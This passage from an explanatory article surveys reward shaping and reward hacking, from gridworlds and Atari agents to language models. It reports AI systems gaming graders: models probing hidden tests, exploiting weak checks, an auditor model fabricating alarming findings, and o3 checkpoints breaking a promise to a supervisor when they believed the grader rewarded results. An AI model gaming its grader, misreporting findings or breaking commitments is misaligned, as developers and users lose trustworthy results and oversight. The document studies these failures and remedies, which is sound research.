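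A milder version appears when an agent plays Montezuma's Revenge with random network distillation, the bonus based on prediction error. Once the agent has run out of easy novelty, it starts to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

### Taking the bonus back

Researchers have tried to convert arbitrary bonuses into safe ones, but their guarantees have not always been correct. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a conversion for any fixed bonus that depends on the state and action. Behboudian and colleagues later proved that this conversion protects only the first action of a trajectory. They proposed fading the bonus out during training instead, so that the agent finishes on the task's own reward.

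*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, potential-based intrinsic motivation, that lets the agent keep its bonuses until the last step of an episode and then subtracts them all. The subtraction accounts for discounting, so the total discounted bonus is zero whatever the agent did. An agent that watched television all episode would lose all the bonuses it had received for watching. The method needs episodes that end and a bonus that does not depend on the agent's later actions. In two small test worlds, it stopped the agent from settling on a worse policy, and in some cases it sped up training.

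Allowing for discounting becomes a problem in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a final penalty of about 2.7 in a 100-step episode and about 23,000 in a 1,000-step episode.

The same team then generalised the method so that bonuses can be cancelled sooner. In generalised reward matching, the designer chooses when to cancel each bonus, as long as every bonus is cancelled in full and never before the agent receives it. With a delay of one step, the agent receives Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/γ at step t, where Fₜ is the original bonus, and the final bonus is cancelled when the episode ends. With no delay, each bonus is cancelled immediately and the agent gets no help.

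The method in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps separate estimates of the future points and future bonuses that each action will bring, and changes a bonus only where it would alter which actions look good. Suppose the agent's current behaviour in some state is worth 10 in points and 2 in bonuses, or 12 altogether. Jumping towards a skull is worth 9 in points and 5 in bonuses, so its total of 14 makes it look better even though it earns fewer points. The method cuts the bonus until the total is just below 12. If an action is at least as good in points as the current behaviour but its bonus makes it look worse, the method raises the bonus.

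This action-dependent method works without fixed episodes and allows the total bonus to depend on what the agent does. The proof assumes accurate estimates and a learning algorithm that does not settle on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve. In practice, the estimates come from neural networks and are poor early in training, so the team also tested a version that phases in the correction.

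They compared all these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, using random network distillation as the bonus.

| Method | What happens to the bonus | Points, compared with the unmodified bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Fading out | It shrinks to zero by halfway through training | Good at first, then a sharp fall with no recovery |
| Potential-based intrinsic motivation | The agent repays it when the episode ends | None at any time |
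| Generalised reward matching | The agent repays it one step later | Lower |
| Action-dependent shaping | The method corrects it where it would change the preferred action | Higher, but only the phased-in version was significantly so |

This evidence comes from one game and one type of bonus, with 20 runs for most methods but only one for each version of potential-based intrinsic motivation. Still, it shows that a bonus can satisfy the theorem and be useless for learning. Taking the bonus back later removes the incentive to watch television, but can also remove most of the incentive to explore.

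In the second half of training, the agent whose bonus was faded out was learning from the game's own score, which is exactly what its designers wanted it to maximise. It still did worse than agents that kept receiving a bonus.

### A better reward for a weaker agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto studied this possibility in 2009, and Sorg later developed it with Singh and Lewis. They separated the designer's goal from the agent's reward and looked for the reward that makes a particular agent do best on the goal. If M is the designer's score for a trajectory, the optimal reward is the r that maximises

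E[M(trajectory) | the agent trains on r].

This is the optimal reward problem. An agent that learned and planned perfectly would do as well as possible with a reward simply defined as M, but a limited agent may do better with a different reward.

On Klassen's road, suppose an agent compares only the immediate rewards of its next moves. Under the original reward, moving forward and moving back both give a reward of −1 in the middle of the road, so the agent wanders. With the plain bonus of 3, moving forward gives 2 and moving back gives −1, so it goes straight to the goal, but the same bonus makes a far-sighted agent go back and forth.

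| Agent | Original reward | With 3 for each move forward | With the change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one move ahead | Wanders | Rides to the goal | Rides to the goal |
| Adds up all future rewards | Rides to the goal | Rides back and forth | Rides to the goal |

The plain bonus works well for the short-sighted agent, so a designer who tested it only on that agent would find nothing wrong. Replacing the agent with a more capable one would then make the behaviour worse.

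Changing the discount factor can have the same effect. With the plain bonus and γ = 0.99, riding back and forth forever is worth about 51 and the direct ride about 103. With γ = 0.999, riding back and forth is worth about 501 and the direct ride about 106.

Gupta and colleagues search for an optimal reward with a two-level algorithm. The inner level trains an agent on a blend of the task's reward and the designer's hints. The outer level scores that agent on the task's reward alone and adjusts the blend, and can reduce a misleading hint's weight to zero. It also favours blends that work with a small discount factor, because these give the agent useful feedback sooner.

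They also proved that a suitable blend can cancel a known bias in common policy-gradient algorithms, but a reward that corrects one algorithm's bias may distort learning in an algorithm without that bias. The outer level also needs a sound task reward. If it scored agents on points in CoastRunners, it would favour the blend that best trains the boat to circle for points.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

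Most designers search for such a reward by hand. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. Designers adjust the numbers, train an agent, look at the result and adjust again. The final reward may therefore suit the particular algorithm they used.

Booth and colleagues tested this in Hungry Thirsty, the grid world from their study of how people write rewards. Food is in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it is hungry unless it has just eaten. The designer's score is the number of the 200 steps that the agent spends fed. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

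Singh, Lewis and Barto had found the best reward for an earlier version of this task:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Fed | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The penalty for being hungry is slightly smaller when the agent isn't thirsty, which encourages it to drink, although drinking isn't part of the designer's score. The reward is also twice as large when the agent is fed and thirsty as when it is fed and not thirsty. Few people would choose those values if they were rating how good each situation is.

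Booth and colleagues chose each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1. They removed combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. For each one, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and counted the steps the agents spent fed during training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked all the rewards again.

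The rankings barely agreed. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 across three discount factors and was 0.11 between two learning rates. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since there were only ten agents per reward, but differences between individual rewards held up in larger tests. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further runs, agents trained on it with a discount factor of 0.8 were fed for an estimated 87,000 to 102,000 steps, compared with only 5,000 to 20,000 for those trained with 0.99.

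The team also compared Q-learning with three deep learning algorithms, DDQN, PPO and A2C. These take longer to train, so the team used 107 expert-written rewards that encoded the task correctly in easy layouts. Agreement was again close to zero for most pairs of algorithms. PPO and A2C agreed somewhat more, with a tau of 0.25, and both did best with the designer's own score as the reward. In the most extreme case, a reward produced about 232,000 fed steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C. The gap shrank in 30 new runs, as often happens when researchers retest the most extreme result, but it was still large, at roughly 139,000 against 15,000.

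The 107 rewards came from the 30 experts in the reward-writing study, who worked or studied at four US universities. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and anyone whose agent finished in the top ten got a $10 bonus. On average, each expert tried about four rewards. Every available algorithm could learn from the designer's plain score, but 97% of the experts added shaping.

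Booth and colleagues counted an expert as having overfitted if a reward the expert had discarded did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One expert discarded a reward that produced about 138,000 fed steps with DDQN and submitted one with much larger reward values that produced about 1,000. The test is fairly strict on the experts, because a discarded reward needed only about four more fed steps per 200-step episode to count as clearly better, and the algorithm could be one the expert had never meant to use.

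Overfitting of this kind slows learning or limits what a particular algorithm achieves, but the reward may still describe the right task. The 53% of experts whose rewards failed to encode the task made a more serious mistake, and the layout of the grid often hid it. The best policy was the right one under 83% of the rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners. One expert gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for being fed but thirsty and 1.0 for being fed and not thirsty. Under this reward, the best policy was to fetch the food when it was close, but to remain hungry and not thirsty when it was far away.

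Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and one that is treated as a setting of the learning algorithm and adjusted whenever the algorithm changes. Knox and colleagues also advise designers to keep the true reward separate from any shaping and to report the agent's return on both. Separating the two would also make research results easier to interpret. If researchers tune a reward to their algorithm and performance drops when they remove part of the algorithm, it may be because the reward no longer suits the altered algorithm.

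The advice is easy to follow in Hungry Thirsty, where the true score is a simple count. In driving, progress, comfort, risk and the interests of other road users all matter, and designers have no agreed formula for combining them. They often cannot be sure which parts of their reward define the goal and which are only meant to help the agent learn.

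## What happens to the intended goal as the optimiser gets stronger?

A flawed reward may do no visible harm until an agent is good enough to exploit it. To test how much an agent's strength matters, Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments. They trained agents of varying strength on these rewards, then scored the agents on a true reward they had not used in training.

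In the traffic environment, the agent controls one or more cars where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one, and the other cars imitate human drivers. In the COVID environment, it decides each day whether to tighten, relax or keep the social-distancing rules, and it sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the glucose environment, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The last environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

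Pan and colleagues sort the flaws into three kinds:

- **Wrong weights** ("misweighting"). The reward includes everything the designer cares about but gets the relative importance wrong, for instance by penalising hard acceleration too little.
- **Wrong concept** ("ontological"). The reward measures something else in place of the goal, such as the average speed of traffic instead of the average commute time.
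- **Wrong scope**. The reward covers only part of the world. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) tested nine proxy rewards on increasingly strong agents. The agents were strengthened mainly by enlarging their neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the environment. As they got stronger, the true reward, which measures the intended goal, fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly.

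| Environment | Flaw | What the proxy does | True reward fell? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weights | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Weights | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Concept | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Monitors speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Weights | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
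| COVID | Concept | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weights | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Concept | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Concept | Uses health risk instead of financial cost | Yes | No |

Only one of the four rewards with wrong weights led to a fall, whereas three of the four that measured the wrong concept did, as did the only one with the wrong scope. Nine hand-made examples are too few to establish a rule, and the categories overlap. For example, the COVID reward that ignores political cost could also be described as giving it a weight of zero.

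The glucose result also depends heavily on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment, with an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. The larger networks did worse on that measure. Pan and colleagues had in mind a patient who would choose the cheapest treatment. A patient who cared mostly about safety would think the larger networks served the goal better.

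### The car that would not merge

The clearest case is the highway ramp, where the designer wants short commutes but the proxy is average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp, which let the many cars on the highway keep their speed but left anyone in the stopped car stuck.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car merges, the highway traffic slows from 30 to 28 metres per second and the merging car averages 20, so the average speed is 27.6. If it stops on the ramp, the highway traffic stays at 30 and the average speed is 28.6, counting the stopped car as zero. Over a kilometre, the average trip takes 36 seconds if the car merges, but 60 seconds if it stops and needs ten minutes to get through.

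In the COVID environment, larger networks tightened the rules earlier than smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which the proxy rewarded. The true reward also counted the political damage of imposing rules when the public could see little sign of an outbreak.

Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions. The agent behaves acceptably up to some network size. Above that size, it switches to a different strategy, and proxy reward jumps while true reward drops sharply. A designer who tested only the smaller networks and extrapolated would expect the larger ones to merge a little better.

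Checking the proxy against the true reward in advance would not have reliably revealed the problem either. The team measured the correlation between the two over 30 runs of each policy they examined, and it was usually strongly positive, even for trained agents that were hacking the reward. The only negative correlation they found was in the merging task with average speed as the proxy.

They then tested three detectors for finding bad policies without using the true reward. Each compared a policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had judged acceptable. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 89% on the traffic bottleneck but 45% on COVID. Another scored 88% on COVID but 57% on the traffic reward with the wrong scope. All three fell below 60% on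 at least one task, so a designer would not know beforehand which one to trust.

### The pacifist plane

In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded long survival and penalised shooting, while the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Larger networks earned more of both rewards, even though the game awards points for destroying enemies. They shot less, but they flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earn points.

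The agents used their extra skill to do something that increased both rewards. The proxy was still flawed. Some agents earned a high reward for pacifism by exploiting a simulator bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the clock ran.

Pan and colleagues also tested three kinds of optimiser strength other than network size. For one, they let the agent in the traffic simulation choose its acceleration more precisely. For another, they raised the rate of random testing in the COVID simulation, which gave the agent better information. True reward fell in both cases, though only slightly for COVID, while proxy reward stayed about the same. Because the stronger agents did not earn more proxy reward, this is weaker evidence that harder optimisation caused the fall in true reward.

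They also varied the number of training steps in Riverraid, using a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. Both rewards rose at first, and then true reward fell as the proxy kept rising. Yet their summary of the nine proxies lists the Riverraid reward with wrong weights among those that caused no fall. The paper does not explain the difference, but the summary probably reflects the experiments on network size. If so, the same flawed reward could do harm when training lasts longer but not when the network grows. The two passages may also describe different proxies, because one defines the true reward as scoring points with smooth movement and the other as staying alive with smooth movement. If they describe the same proxy, strengthening the optimiser in some way reduced true reward for six of the nine proxies instead of five.

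### Language models and their graders

Pan and colleagues trained small networks from scratch. A language model has already learned a great deal about code and tests before reinforcement learning begins, and its reward often comes from a grader such as a test suite. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were hacking their rewards. In its 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found the model using its intermediate submissions to uncover information about hidden tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

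When a newer, stronger model cheats more, this fits the pattern from the traffic simulator. But commercial models also differ in their training data, graders and safety training. Outsiders cannot retrain these models to separate the causes, as they can with smaller open models.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, in 325 runs. The grader gave 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing either the full tests or a weaker check. In one set of problems, the weaker check covered only the examples shown in the prompt, a flaw of scope. In the other set, the model could influence the check, a flaw that does not fit neatly into any of Pan and colleagues' three kinds.

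Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. In these runs, how often a model hacked at the start was a poor predictor of how soon it reached onset. Some models with higher starting rates took longer to reach it, and training could quickly amplify a hack that had been rare.

Generating more attempts at each problem could make hacking start earlier. If a model hacks in 1% of its attempts, a group of 16 contains at least one hack about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. Under GRPO, the training method in these runs, the credit a hack receives depends on how the rest of its group did. If one hack succeeds and the other 15 attempts fail, the hack gets a credit of +3.87. If eight of the others solve the problem properly, the hack and each correct solution get only +0.88.

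Training on easy problems first led to hacking earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because the hard problems are then concentrated late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks.

They also built a simulator that predicts onset from a few smaller runs. After they fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median onset for the larger model under eight new training set-ups with an average error of 11%. Using five real runs of each set-up as the prediction gave an error of 24%. Both errors were zero in the set-up with the lowest learning rate, probably because none of those runs reached the threshold. The team recorded all such runs as reaching it on the last step.

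The simulator also helped the team choose four orders for the training problems. In real runs, these delayed the onset of hacking by 97% on average compared with four ordinary orders, so a designer can get almost twice as much training before hacking begins with the same model and exploitable grader. The rate of correct, honest solutions before onset was also about 5% higher in relative terms. The team doesn't report whether the larger model starts hacking sooner than the smaller one, which would be the closest comparison with Pan and colleagues' main result.

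Models also exploit graders outside programming. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with different loopholes, including one in which the model evaluates itself. The models often learned to use these loopholes without being told to. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 as an auditor to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. They first rewarded it based on how concerning its findings were, and then with a pass or fail on targets with a planted behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

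Rosu and Wang then changed the reward so that it no longer favoured invented findings. A judge compared two investigations of the same target, and half of the training used targets with nothing to find. With this reward, audit quality rose steadily over three passes through the training data and reached 72.7, against 68.0 for Opus 4.6, a larger Anthropic model.

Restraining the optimiser, like changing the reward, can reduce hacking. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a penalty that keeps a model close to a reference version of its usual character during reinforcement learning. Hacking fell from between 42% and 55% of answers to at most 0.2%, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. This result comes from restraining the optimiser, so it is not evidence that strengthening the optimiser would have had the same effect.

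### Back to the gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted the *AI Safety Gridworlds* environments into text for language models. These environments have separate visible and true rewards. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions but did not explain the goal or the reward.

They first tested four large models without further training, then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters) using the visible reward as the proxy. Before this training, the smaller models scored close to the minimum on everything and showed no gap between proxy and true reward.

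In the Absent Supervisor environment, the short route to the goal crosses a penalty tile. The true reward always counts this penalty, but the visible reward counts it only when a supervisor is present. The visible reward's flaw is therefore one of scope, and every model in the table exploited it.

| Model | Trained on this task? | Proxy reward | True reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 14.8 | 0.4 | 14.4 |
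| GPT-5-mini | No | 28.1 | 13.4 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | No | 22.5 | 5.4 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | No | 25.8 | 12.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Yes | about 25 | about 10 | about 15 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Yes | about 40 | about 25 | about 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao write that the gap narrows for the 14-billion-parameter model, but their rounded figures give about 15 for both that model and the 7-billion one. The gap is similar across all six models, so it looks like a fixed penalty for taking the shortcut whenever the supervisor is away. The true reward rose with size, from near zero for the two smallest trained models to about 10 and then 25. The larger models still exploited the flaw, but they were much better at reaching the goal, which also counted towards the true reward. This resembles the pacifist plane more than the car on the ramp. The result is tentative because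 one of the three 7-billion runs stalled and the 14-billion run stopped before training had settled.

The larger model did no better in Boat Race, a simplified relative of CoastRunners. The agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps. The models learned to step on and off a single arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models both ended with a proxy reward of about 22 and a true reward of about 0.

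Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without any training on the task, earning 24 on the proxy and 48 on the true reward. Racing therefore scored slightly higher than looping on the proxy, so the learning algorithm was partly at fault by the test in the first section. Çağatan and Zhao agree that exploration failed. The models could read the grid well enough to spot the nearest reward at once, and training reinforced that choice before they had tried a full lap. But racing earned only about two points more than looping on the proxy, so even a thorough optimiser would have had little incentive to race.

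They tried several remedies of the kind that help when exploration or credit assignment is the problem:

- They replaced GRPO with GiGPO, which assigns credit to individual steps. The models learned the same strategies.
- They told the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move. In Absent Supervisor, it explored more at first and then settled on the shortcut anyway.
- They let the model see its last ten steps instead of its last two, with no improvement.
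- They added a bonus for randomness. A small one changed almost nothing in the flawed environments, and one ten times larger made the model's output incoherent.

Çağatan and Zhao also attribute the failure in Absent Supervisor to insufficient exploration, because the models never discovered the safe route. However, discovering it would probably not have helped, because the proxy reward is higher for the shortcut when the supervisor is away. A model that had tried both routes would still have learned to take the shortcut.

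More computation did help GPT-5-mini in Boat Race without training on the proxy. Its true reward rose from 12.7 at the default reasoning effort to 21.2 at high effort. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct that the aim was to complete laps raised its true reward from −9 to 22. A more capable model may therefore do better on a flawed task if it works out what the designer wants and acts on that. Training on the proxy rewards this only when the intended behaviour also scores well on the proxy.

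In Island Navigation, by contrast, the visible reward and the true reward are the same. The smaller models still failed by walking into the water, which ended the attempt quickly and avoided the penalty of 1 for each further step. But reaching the goal scored best, so a stronger model could gain by learning to do it. One of the three 14-billion-parameter runs did, and earned close to the maximum.

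### Do models come to pursue the grader's approval?

A language model whose code passes its tests may have learned to write good code, or learned a trick that works on tests of that sort. It may also be working out what the grader rewards and doing that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and a model that follows its developer's intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

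*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by Højmark and colleagues, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can hack by habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about rewards. A reward-seeking model can behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

To separate the possibilities, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They generated thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages and trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

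grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it and users do not) − (rate when users prefer it and the grader does not).

If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the users' preference would have a negative gap. The grader and users must have opposing preferences in this comparison because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

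The team applied this method to checkpoints saved at different stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, the developer and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap changed much less over training, so the models had not simply become more obedient to authority in general.

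A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not complete its task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, and the other set swapped the two goals. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
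|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Of the two checkpoints, the late one was less honest when it believed the grader wanted results and more honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A developer who tested it only where the grader seemed to want honesty would have seen an improvement. The late checkpoint also broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the invented documents.

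This choice was often explicit in the late checkpoint's reasoning. Counting mentions of graders would have been less informative, because on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the o3 run reasoned openly about graders at nearly the same rate (30% and 32% of cases).

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version favoured. They also tested a version of the same model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less for a similar model based on Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's view that this model had learned the hacking less thoroughly.

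The o3 results come from a single training run, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. In December 2026, a LessWrong post, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatic graders, and did not find the effect. This shows that such training need not produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the original finding, because Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways.

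One possible reason for the difference is how varied the training was. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model trains for 10,000 steps spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that works on only one kind of task can be reinforced in at most 100 steps, while a habit of working out what the grader wants can be reinforced in all 10,000. In the simple model, enough diversity lets reward-seeking prevail even if it is very rare at the start. If real training works the same way, the common practice of adding more kinds of task to make a model's skills more general could also make it attend more to the grader.

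Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims to replace such arguments with measurement. Its method, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes mathematically which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team verified the method across different training pipelines.

### Turner's objection

Much of this discussion assumes that an agent trained on a reward might come to want reward. Alex Turner disputed that assumption in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. As Højmark and colleagues put his point, a model can reliably earn high reward without any concept of reward. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes an example that draws on Turner's essay. A robot might learn the rule "if there is trash in front of me, grab it". Training strengthens the rule because following it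 has led to reward, but the rule itself is only about trash.

The objection is right about most of the agents in this section. Nothing suggests that the car on the ramp represents average speed as something to maximise. Training strengthened its habit of stopping because stopping scored well. But the passengers are stuck whether or not the car represents speed this way, so the objection doesn't show that a flawed reward is any safer to optimise.

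It does help explain why agents sometimes fail to maximise even the reward they have. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the same team, in which small agents had bodily "needs" that they could easily reset by pressing a button. The agents learned to press the button and stopped solving their task, although solving it would have earned more reward. Like the Qwen models with their single arrow, they kept doing what had earned reward early on.

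The o3 results are evidence against a stronger version of the objection, which holds that models would not come to pursue reward at all. The late checkpoint's behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader, which would not have happened if it simply had a fixed habit of breaking promises. But the experiment can't show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that would do equally well in training, and that none of them is certain to arise.

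If a model has learned a particular trick, correcting the grader so that it no longer rewards the trick creates training pressure to remove it. A model that seeks reward itself, and can predict what the corrected grader will reward, will switch to doing that. It then gets as much reward as a model that pursues the designer's goal, so further training on that grader won't favour one over the other.

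## Why does optimising a flawed reward often help first and hurt later?

In one of Pan and colleagues' experiments, an agent playing Riverraid at first got better at the intended task and then got worse, although its proxy reward kept rising. This reversal is an example of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

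Karwowski and colleagues give the example of exams. Marks normally reflect what students know, but students under enough pressure to get good marks may cheat, which raises their marks without adding to their knowledge. In reinforcement learning, Goodharting means that true reward first rises and then falls as the agent optimises the proxy harder. Goodhart's law describes this pattern but doesn't explain it, and Karwowski and colleagues found a geometric explanation for why it occurs in Markov decision processes.

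### Behaviour as a shape with flat sides

A policy's occupancy measure gives how often each state-action pair occurs under that policy. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per pair. The policy's value is the sum of the frequencies weighted by the rewards, so a reward function defines a direction in this space, and the policy's value depends only on how far its point lies in that direction.

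The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, and the other points correspond to policies that act partly at random. The shape has sides because no frequency can be negative and because an agent can act in a state only as often as it reaches that state.

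Value is linear over this shape, so a point halfway between two others has a value halfway between theirs. Along a straight line, the true reward can rise, fall or stay the same, but it cannot rise and then fall. Goodharting can therefore happen only if the path of training bends, and the sides of the shape can make it bend.

### The boat's route to the lagoon

The boat from the first section chooses once between idling, circling and racing, so its three options form the corners of a triangle. With target points on the horizontal axis and race progress on the vertical axis, idling is at (0, 0), circling at (4, 0) and racing at (0, 2). The true reward counts only progress, so its direction is straight up. The proxy gives target points and progress a weight of 1 each, so its direction is diagonal, (1, 1).

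Suppose the boat starts at (0.2, 0.2). The proxy rises fastest if the boat gains points and progress equally, which the boat can do by idling less. At (1.33, 1.33), it has no idle time left, so it can circle more only by racing less. Circling is worth 4 on the proxy and racing only 2, so the boat moves along the edge of the triangle to (4, 0).

| Stage | Idles | Circles | Races | Proxy reward | True reward |
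|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 85% | 5% | 10% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Idling has run out | 0% | 33% | 67% | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4 | 0 |

While the boat still had idle time, it could use that time to both circle more and race more. Once the idle time ran out, spending more time on one meant spending less on the other.

In general, if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, an agent that starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction will also increase its true reward. When it reaches a side, it has to move along it, and true reward may keep rising or begin to fall, depending on how the side slopes. In larger problems the path meets many sides, and true reward may begin to fall at any of these turns.

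Karwowski and colleagues also proved that the proxy reward gained per unit of distance never increases along this path. For the boat, it drops from 1.41 on the diagonal to 0.45 on the edge. The edge is 72 degrees away from the proxy's direction, so the proxy's original agreement with the true reward is now a poor guide to where the boat is going. This explains why Goodharting becomes more likely with more optimisation pressure, and is the basis of a rule for stopping training early.

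The explanation assumes that training roughly follows the steepest path, which depends on how the algorithm measures distance. If the algorithm measured distance by the three frequencies (idling, circling and racing) instead of by points and progress, the boat would replace idling directly with circling. It would keep racing 10% of the time until it no longer idled, so true reward would stay at 0.2 and then fall to 0 without ever improving. The boat ends up in the lagoon on either path.

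*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a language model was trained for legal reasoning with a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed around zero. The surface features changed in the way the proxy rewarded, but the true reward did not improve even at the start.

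### How wrong can the weights be?

Suppose the designer gives target points a weight of 1 and race progress a weight of *a*. Circling still earns 4, and racing now earns 2*a*, so a fully trained boat races if *a* is greater than 2 and circles if it is less.

| Weight on progress | Proxy reward for racing | True reward when idling runs out | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
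| 1.9 | 3.8 | 1.55 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.57 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.82 | 2 |

All these weights are wrong, since target points should count for nothing. But the error is harmless in the end if a is 2.1 and ruinous if a is 1.9. The two cases are almost impossible to tell apart early in training, because the true reward reaches 1.57 in one and 1.55 in the other before they diverge. A small change in the weights can matter this much because the best policy is always at a corner, and a slight change in the proxy's direction can move the best policy from one corner to another.

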